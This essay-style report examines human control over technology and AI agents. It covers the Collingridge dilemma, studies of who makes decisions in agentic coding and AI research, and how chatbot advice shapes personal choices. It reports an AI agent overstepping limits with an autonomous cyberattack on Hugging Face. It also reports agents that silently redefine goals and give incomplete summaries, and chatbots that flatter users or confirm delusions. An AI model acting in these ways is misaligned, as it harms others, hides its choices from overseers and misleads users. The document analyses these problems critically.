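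Technological systems can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting) adds later phases to Hughes's account, in which mature systems change their form, meet opposition or shrink. The Collingridge dilemma is best understood as a claim about the timing and difficulty of control, and the difficulty varies a great deal from one technology to another.

Collingridge concentrated on reducing that cost. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, which usually means many small units instead of a few large ones with specialised infrastructure. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more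 electricity, so the forecast comes true and the planners never learn whether a smaller system would have been enough. Experts can make matters worse if a few of them dominate a field. In the 1930s, for instance, the findings of the leading authority on lead in the environment set the threshold for safe exposure at the wrong level.

Genus and Stirling sympathise with this approach but point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say without explaining how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against powerful opponents. Flexibility also costs money. A bank that keeps its underwriters after buying a scoring system pays for both, and its shareholders may see only the extra expense.

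### Early anticipation and staged experiments

Most attempts to escape the dilemma involve getting the missing knowledge sooner. Researchers imagine how people might use a technology, consult those it may affect and apply the results to its design. The Human Genome Project, for example, had a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of its work. Andrews describes the aim of such methods as turning unanticipated effects into anticipated ones, and groups the methods by type of reasoning: analogy with past technologies, close study of people's everyday practices, or projection of how whole systems will behave.

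Any such exercise will miss some surprises. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) adds that anticipation can direct attention to the wrong dangers. Early debate about nanotechnology focused on "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who invented the scenario, later agreed that it was unlikely and that other concerns deserved more attention. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that preparing for expected dangers can also use up resources that people need for coping with unexpected ones. Even a correct forecast will not prevent harm if the courts and the legislature wait until someone is hurt before they act.

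The gradual trials that van de Poel favours would delay lock-in while people learn. He argues that introducing a technology people have little experience of operating is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. To set out what would make such experiments acceptable, he adapted the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) into sixteen conditions. These include monitoring the experiment, being able to stop it, increasing its scale gradually, and sharing its risks and benefits fairly. He treats the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and accepts that weightier moral reasons can override them.

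Van de Poel thinks that informed consent, which patients give in drug trials, does not work for technology. Nobody can find everyone a technology might affect, a single refusal would block it however large its benefits, and the information people would need may not exist. He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. To stop a majority from sacrificing a few people, he adds that those affected must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that vulnerable people need special protection or a particular share of the benefits.

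The snowmobile case shows where this approach fails. The schoolteacher's fishing trips were in effect a small trial, but they revealed nothing about reindeer herding, because the damage came from many people using the machines together. A family could not have withdrawn by keeping its skis either, because its neighbours' machines would still have made the reindeer wild. Some harms also take too long to appear. Van de Poel notes that we have learned very little from fifty years of nuclear power about storing its waste for up to 10,000 years. There may be nobody in charge, since companies, engineers, governments and users carry out these experiments between them. Van de Poel asks for a clear division of responsibility, but a company that expects its rivals to overtake it during a slow trial has a reason not to accept its share.

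Staged trials are most useful for harms that appear quickly and among the participants. Anticipation matters more when harm appears only at full scale or when a single failure could be irreversible. Neither method gives anyone the authority to stop a technology, and without that authority, even good evidence can't be acted on in time.

### Does "unintended" describe the effects of AI?

Drift and the Collingridge dilemma both begin with people who cannot foresee the consequences of what they are starting, but many AI developers speak as if they can. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that dire warnings about AI come from the people who build it as well as from politicians and outside critics. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,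 put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Zachary thinks that people who give such warnings treat technology as an autonomous force to which they can only add guardrails. He wants scholars to return to Winner's work because academic theories of how people shape technology have had so little effect on this way of thinking.

Developers may publicly predict an effect without intending it. One test of intent is whether the plan would have failed without the effect. Suppose a company buys an AI system to run its call centre with half the staff. If nobody leaves, the company saves nothing, so it intends the job losses as a means of saving money. Suppose another company buys the same system to answer more calls with the same staff. If customers then desert a competitor, whose staff lose their jobs, those losses are a side effect. Moral philosophers draw a similar line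 between a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror and one who bombs an arms factory knowing that civilians nearby will die. Many of them judge the second pilot less harshly, but they still require the aim to be important enough to justify the deaths, because a foreseen side effect also needs justification.

The word "unintended" can hide this, because people hear it as "unforeseen". Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, found that advisers had repeatedly told presidents what was likely to happen in Vietnam, and that the presidents had continued the war because the alternatives looked worse. Many Americans believed instead that their presidents had stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time, and this belief spared the presidents from having to defend their choice.

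Winner's phrase "not not intended" only partly fits AI. As he describes, developers of general-purpose systems count on users to find applications that nobody planned. But a company that publishes warnings and builds safeguards is trying to prevent some of the harms, whether or not it succeeds.

The warnings don't remove the Collingridge dilemma either. A legislator who hears that there is a 25 per cent chance of a very bad outcome still doesn't know which harm to prevent or which rule would prevent it. Other experts may also dispute the figure, in which case control has to wait for agreement as well as knowledge.

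Warnings can even speed up what they describe. Zachary's example is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that uranium bombs might soon be possible and that German research was advancing. The letter helped start the American programme that built the bomb, while Germany never made a sustained effort. This is the opposite of Merton's self-defeating prediction, in which the forecast prevents the event. The example is imperfect, though, because Einstein also asked Roosevelt to support faster experimental work, which made the letter as much a request as a warning. Technology and Society notes that a single statement from one of today's AI companies can likewise both call for caution and attract support for further development.

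"Unintended" fits AI best when it describes the combined effect of many decisions. A firm that buys an AI agent to approve invoices probably has no view on what happens if most firms, courts and ministries do something similar. That effect could come about the way traditional herding ended. Kulveit and colleagues have described such a result in print, so companies and legislatures have had notice and can't call it unforeseen. Like the fifty banks, companies might have to act together to prevent it, or a legislature might have to step in.

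## Which decisions people hand to AI agents

A firm that buys an AI agent to approve invoices makes one large decision, and the agent then makes thousands of small ones. How much power the firm has handed over depends on what those small decisions determine.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or asks a question,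 or the user interrupts. The work between a prompt and the next stop is called a turn.

Suppose an analyst at a bank asks an agent to find out why the report on overdue loans disagrees with the ledger, and to fix it. The agent finds the program that produces the report, reads it and runs it on last month's data. It discovers that the report counts a loan as overdue 30 days after a missed payment, while the ledger starts counting only when the bank has sent a reminder. The agent changes the report to match the ledger, runs the bank's tests and writes a short summary. Most of its decisions, such as which file to open first, make no difference to anyone. But its decision to change the report rather than the ledger changes which borrowers the report lists as late.

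### What agents can do

The best-known measure of agents' capability is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The 50 per cent time horizon, as defined by Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is the human completion time of tasks that a model solves with 50 per cent probability. METR's standard method assumes that the probability of success p falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

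p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. A horizon of five hours therefore describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish it in minutes.

The length of task an AI model can finish, measured by how long it takes a person, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles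 roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

The trend's direction is much clearer than the individual figures. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

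Models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Training them to choose a research direction is harder, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This gives people a practical reason to keep some decisions and hand over others.

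### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who makes the decisions when people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labelled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning covers the aim, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished, while execution covers details such as the files to edit, the code to write and the commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

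Claude made three in ten of the planning decisions, which include deciding when the work is done. Anthropic's summary, that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, therefore slightly overstates the people's part.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average fell to about eight when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions. It was highest, at about 16, when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

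A long chain of actions could also follow from a prompt in which the user had already done much of the planning. In typical sessions with novices, Claude took about 5 actions and produced 600 words of output per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in sessions with experts. The pattern held when Anthropic compared work of a similar kind and value by people in similar occupations. The classifier judged expertise at the particular task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow.

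More expert users also succeeded more often. Novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, and other users in 5 to 7 per cent. This suggests that what users contribute still affects the outcome, which is necessary for them to have power over it. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user whose session is going well may look more expert.

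The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as agents that other programs start automatically, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions during such use, so the 70 per cent figure can't be extended to it. The classifications are also hard to check. They matched a stronger model's in most sessions, but the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

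The averages pool all seven months, so they do not show whether the users' share of decisions rose or fell. Over that period, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions, writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 per cent, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 per cent. Users could have given Claude this more valuable work while keeping the same share of the decisions.

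### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and later fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the user base doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

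By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for newer users.

Both can rise because approving and interrupting are different ways of supervising. A new user who checks every action beforehand can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the approval figures even if no one changed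 their habits.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight. That is a fair reading, but the interruption rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the rate is per turn and turns differ in length. The June study found 5 actions per turn for novices and 12 for experts, groups that roughly match new and experienced users. If those figures applied here, new users would interrupt 5 times in 100 turns (500 actions), or once every 100 actions. Experienced users would interrupt 9 times in 100 turns (1,200 actions), or about once every 133 actions. They would then be interrupting less often for the amount of work done, as well as approving fewer actions in advance.

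Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of these stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks one, a classifier might well attribute the planning decision to the user, even though Claude drew up the list. Choosing which options to list would be a form of agenda control, as when the pricing software left the guarantor's loan off the officer's screen.

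Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

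Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they release it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so supervising agents by watching and interrupting them may not work as well.

### Why use lags behind capability

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how difficult a task is for a person and the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time. It still sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Another is that between August and December 2025, Claude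 Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Part of the lag comes from employers' demand for reliability. Few would hand work to an agent that fails half the time. In METR's formula, if b is 1, a model that succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks succeeds on 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks, and reaches 95 per cent only on tasks of about 2 hours. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, whereas a bank has to pay for its agent's mistakes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people about 16 hours. That month, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please, argued that such a record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

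A more sceptical explanation is that agents lack much of the capability they seem to have. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because they need tasks with clear answers.

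Some of the difference comes from how people estimate a task's length. An expert who knows the code may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind, though that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason to think that some of the gap between benchmarks and use is work that agents would get wrong, rather than autonomy that people are withholding.

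### People and agents in AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how agents work in its own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, often from several agents at once. It does not mean that agents did three days' worth of a person's research.

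OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

The fraction is poor evidence because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and decisions take very few of them. "Drop the second experiment" is four words, while the code for that experiment may run to thousands. Applying the same method to a company's staff might greatly understate how much its chief executive decides.

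The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded without help on an estimated 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the update, reports that researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Specialists in pretraining, the first stage, had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas. Another believed they were still better than Codex at judging which ideas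 deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. The researchers were assessing their own importance and may have overstated it, but their answers at least concern where ideas came from rather than the number of words.

People at OpenAI could stop a particular line of research much more easily than they could reduce the total amount of research. In July, OpenAI's agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its managers could therefore halt the work, though they did so only after the attack. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. The computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, and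 the total in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

### When execution settles the direction

Counting decisions can't show who controls the direction of a project, because one decision may matter more than a hundred others. In August 1914 the Kaiser decided to send the German army east against Russia instead of west against France, but he gave way because of his staff's railway timetables, which had seemed to be only a matter of carrying out the plan.

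An agent can change a project's direction while carrying it out by changing what the goal means in practice. The analyst at the bank asked for two figures to agree, and to do that the agent had to choose a definition of "overdue". The analyst can object if the agent mentions the change in its summary, but if it reports only that the figures now match, it has in effect set a policy. GPT-6.2 Astra seems prone to this kind of problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, so its work often drifts away from the task.

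Early technical choices also affect the cost of later ones. Suppose an agent stores a bank's customer records in a form that suits automatic scoring but has no place for a loan officer's notes. Bringing personal judgement back into lending would then require rebuilding the records, even though nobody decided to give it up. Each new program that relies on the records adds to the expense, as each new buyer does in Arthur's model of lock-in.

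Small decisions may also add up to a large change if they move a project in the same direction. Suppose each of n decisions moves a project a small distance d from where its owner would have taken it. The total is typically about d√n if the directions are random, because most of the movements cancel out, and dn if they are all the same. For a chain of 100 actions, that is 10d compared with 100d. A model that consistently prefers to collect more data than a task needs, for example, would produce the larger total without taking any single action that a supervisor would think worth interrupting.

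The same preference can affect every organisation that uses the model. If thousands of firms ask it to build customer databases, they may all end up holding data that none of them asked for. This would be technological drift in Winner's sense, even if every user had made all the planning decisions in their own session.

People keep control of the direction of work if they can see where it is going, compare that with what they wanted, and change it without too much difficulty. The accountant who catches a wrong reconciliation at the end of the month can do this because she knows what the accounts should look like without asking the agent. OpenAI's researchers have a harder task, since agents now monitor many of the training runs whose results the researchers must judge. The researchers also consult one another less. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments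 told OpenAI that attendance had fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers who know about an experiment only from an agent's summary still choose what to do next, but if they simply accept the agent's proposal, their authority is only formal.

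## How advice from AI shapes personal decisions

Researchers take advice from AI when they accept an agent's proposal, and many people now take its advice about their private lives too. A chatbot has no formal authority over the person who consults it, so someone it advises to leave a job can still stay. But it can gain real authority by shaping how the person sees the decision.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister hasn't repaid a £500 loan, and asks what to do. The reply frames the problem as a breach of trust. It lists three options (asking again, setting a deadline or breaking off contact), leaves out forgiving the debt, and gives reasons for setting a deadline. She finds the reasons convincing, sets a deadline, and later repeats them to a friend as her own. Nobody forced her to do this, but if she would have let the matter drop after a reply that called it a misunderstanding,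 the chatbot's output determined what she did.

### Do people follow the advice?

People sought personal guidance in about 6 per cent of roughly 639,000 sampled conversations, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these conversations, and relationships made up 12 per cent.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, use the term "oracle" use for treating a model as an authority on a subjective question, such as by asking it to make a choice rather than help think it through, or to write a finished message rather than comment on a draft. In 68,000 public prompts, they found that oracle use rose between 2023 and 2026. They also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who tended to underestimate how often they used AI in this way, and many were unhappy when they found out. The group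 is too small to show how common this is, but the results suggest that asking people about their reliance on AI is a poor way to measure it.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about a personal matter such as health or work, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

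Some people who follow an AI's advice might have done the same thing without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that could detect whether advice changed people's decisions. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

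Existing opinions may explain part of the contrast. Many people already have a view on how much to give to charity, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement. People also pay attention to the reasons given for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from AI when the justification was bad. Advice probably influences people most when they have not yet made up their minds and receive a plausible argument, which language models can produce on almost any subject.

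### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives examples that predate chatbots. Drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students in a simulated fire followed robots away from the exits. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

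Accepting advice without checking it can also be sensible. A patient who takes an antibiotic her doctor prescribes can't assess the pharmacology, but she knows that doctors are trained and that someone would probably notice if their prescriptions stopped working. Deference is justified when the adviser is a better judge of that kind of question than the person, the person has good grounds for thinking so, and errors would come to light. Deferring to a machine without such grounds is automation bias, even if the machine happens to be right.

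More checking doesn't always help. Suppose a person would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, and a machine is right 90 per cent of the time. If she always follows it, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules it at random in one case out of five, she is right in only

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84 per cent.

Overruling an AI improves a person's decisions only if they can tell, better than chance, when it is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore measures separately how often people replace their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who always defers to the AI gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

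Both measures require a known right answer, and there is none for whether to leave a partner. A better judge of that question would have to know what suits this particular person, and a chatbot usually knows only what the person has typed. (Doctors and officials who review a machine's recommendations more often have facts to check them against, but they have their own reasons for deferring.)

### Cognitive surrender

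In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat wrong answers from AI. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person gives a tool part of the work but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors in using automated tools.

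Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the original test's best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation each time.

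In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People without the AI got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when the AI was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly.

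The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the AI's power, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. Participants consulted the AI on 52.8 per cent of the questions where it was set to be wrong and followed it 79.8 per cent of the time when they did, so they followed it on about 42 per cent of these questions. Access to the AI lowered accuracy on these questions by about 14 percentage points. If the AI affected only the people who consulted it, roughly one in three of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right one. In most of the other cases, they would probably have been wrong without it.

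Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking. A participant who checked the AI's explanation but missed the mistake would look the same in the data as one who never checked, and Shaw and Nave count both as surrender. They accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better judge can be the best policy.

The AI was right about half the time, so people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent accuracy, slightly more than people without it. But their confidence rose from 65 to 77 per cent, about twice as much as their accuracy, and did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers. They had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting about 20 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones.

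Incentives and feedback helped people judge the AI's advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning and not simply more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the result does not show which mattered. A 30-second time limit, tested in the second experiment, lowered accuracy but had no clear effect on how well people told right advice from wrong.

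People seldom get this kind of feedback on personal decisions. Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice never learns how the job would have gone.

### When an adviser needs authority

An adviser whose recommendations people readily accept gains little from the right to give orders. The economist Joshua Gans works out the consequences for companies in *AI as Strategist* (2025). In his model, a strategist, either human or AI, recommends a choice to a manager. A strategist with control can impose the choice. A strategist with only influence has to persuade the manager, who follows the recommendation with probability ρ and otherwise does what he thinks best. Let V be the company's gain when the strategist's choice replaces the manager's own. In a simplified version of the model, influence is worth ρV and control is worth V, so formal authority adds

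(1 − ρ)V.

Gans's full formula also adjusts for differences in confidence between the strategist and the manager.

Gans illustrates the result with two decisions at a manufacturer. Supply chains produce plenty of data, so managers follow the AI's recommendations 85 per cent of the time. Entering a new market has few precedents, so they follow them only 40 per cent of the time. Giving the AI formal authority therefore adds 15 per cent of V in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. Authority adds little where the AI's analysis is strongest, because managers accept its recommendations anyway. It also adds little where data is very scarce, because the AI then has nothing useful to impose. Gans therefore expects the value of authority to peak between these extremes.

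A company might therefore give an AI system no formal authority over its supply chain and still do what it recommends nearly every time.

The paper is a thought experiment. Gans invented the percentages, and he says he assumes rather than shows that AI is strong where data is plentiful and weaker where judgement matters. He also expects managers to agree with the AI more often as its analysis improves. Shaw and Nave's results give reason to doubt this, because their participants usually followed an AI that was wrong half the time. A high ρ may reflect a fluent explanation as much as a good analysis.

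### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of judgement in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

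A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control creates the potential, but a good doctor uses it as the patient would want. An AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three types of disempowerment potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

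| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users generally asked for this direction and seldom objected to it.

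Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm, which these rates do not measure. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but this makes the ratings look more precise than they are, because it counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable than any single rate.

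Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but they are uncertain why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was gradual. Personal topics became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

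Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models to maximise approval might therefore encourage disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial prompts, using a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring responses did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

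Part of the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily. Anthropic found it in 9 per cent of guidance conversations in spring 2026, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships, where Claude has only one side of the story. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, and in tests on such questions the new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor.

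A chatbot can change what a user decides even when it only repeats the user's opinion. If someone sends an angry message after a flattering reply, and a frank reply would have stopped them, the flattering reply determined the outcome.

### The same advice to two people

Good advice can also give a person more power. Bales points out that people can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. Some users told Claude they came to it because they could not find or afford a professional. A tenant who learns how to recover her deposit can do something she could not do before, even if she could have worked out the law herself. Sharma and colleagues agree that relying on a machine is not disempowering in itself. For example, a sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still reaches the harbour she chose.

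This view is most convincing when the advice is about how to reach a goal the person already has. The sailor knows where she wants to go, so she can tell whether the navigation worked. If she asks which destination she should want, she will judge the answer by a standard that the answer itself gave her. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is a further reason for caution, since most participants followed the advice without becoming happier. Still, advice can be useful in ways that a measure of well-being would miss.

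Suppose Amira and Ben each have a job offer in another city, and a chatbot advises both of them to accept. The job would leave them £400 a month better off after rent and offers faster promotion.

Amira has decided to take the job and move if she can afford to save for a house and still visit her father twice a month. She checks the chatbot's figures against rental listings and train fares, finds that she can afford both, and accepts. Ben doesn't know what he wants. He asks the chatbot what he should do, thinks the answer sounds sensible, and accepts. He would badly miss the choir he sings in, but he doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't ask.

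Now suppose the chatbot had given the same figures but recommended staying. Amira would still have moved because the figures met her conditions, but Ben would have stayed. The recommendation determined Ben's choice but didn't affect Amira's, although the figures helped her decide. A formal measure of disempowerment through advice could start from this difference. Amira could still be influenced, since a wrong figure for rent might have changed her mind if she hadn't checked it.

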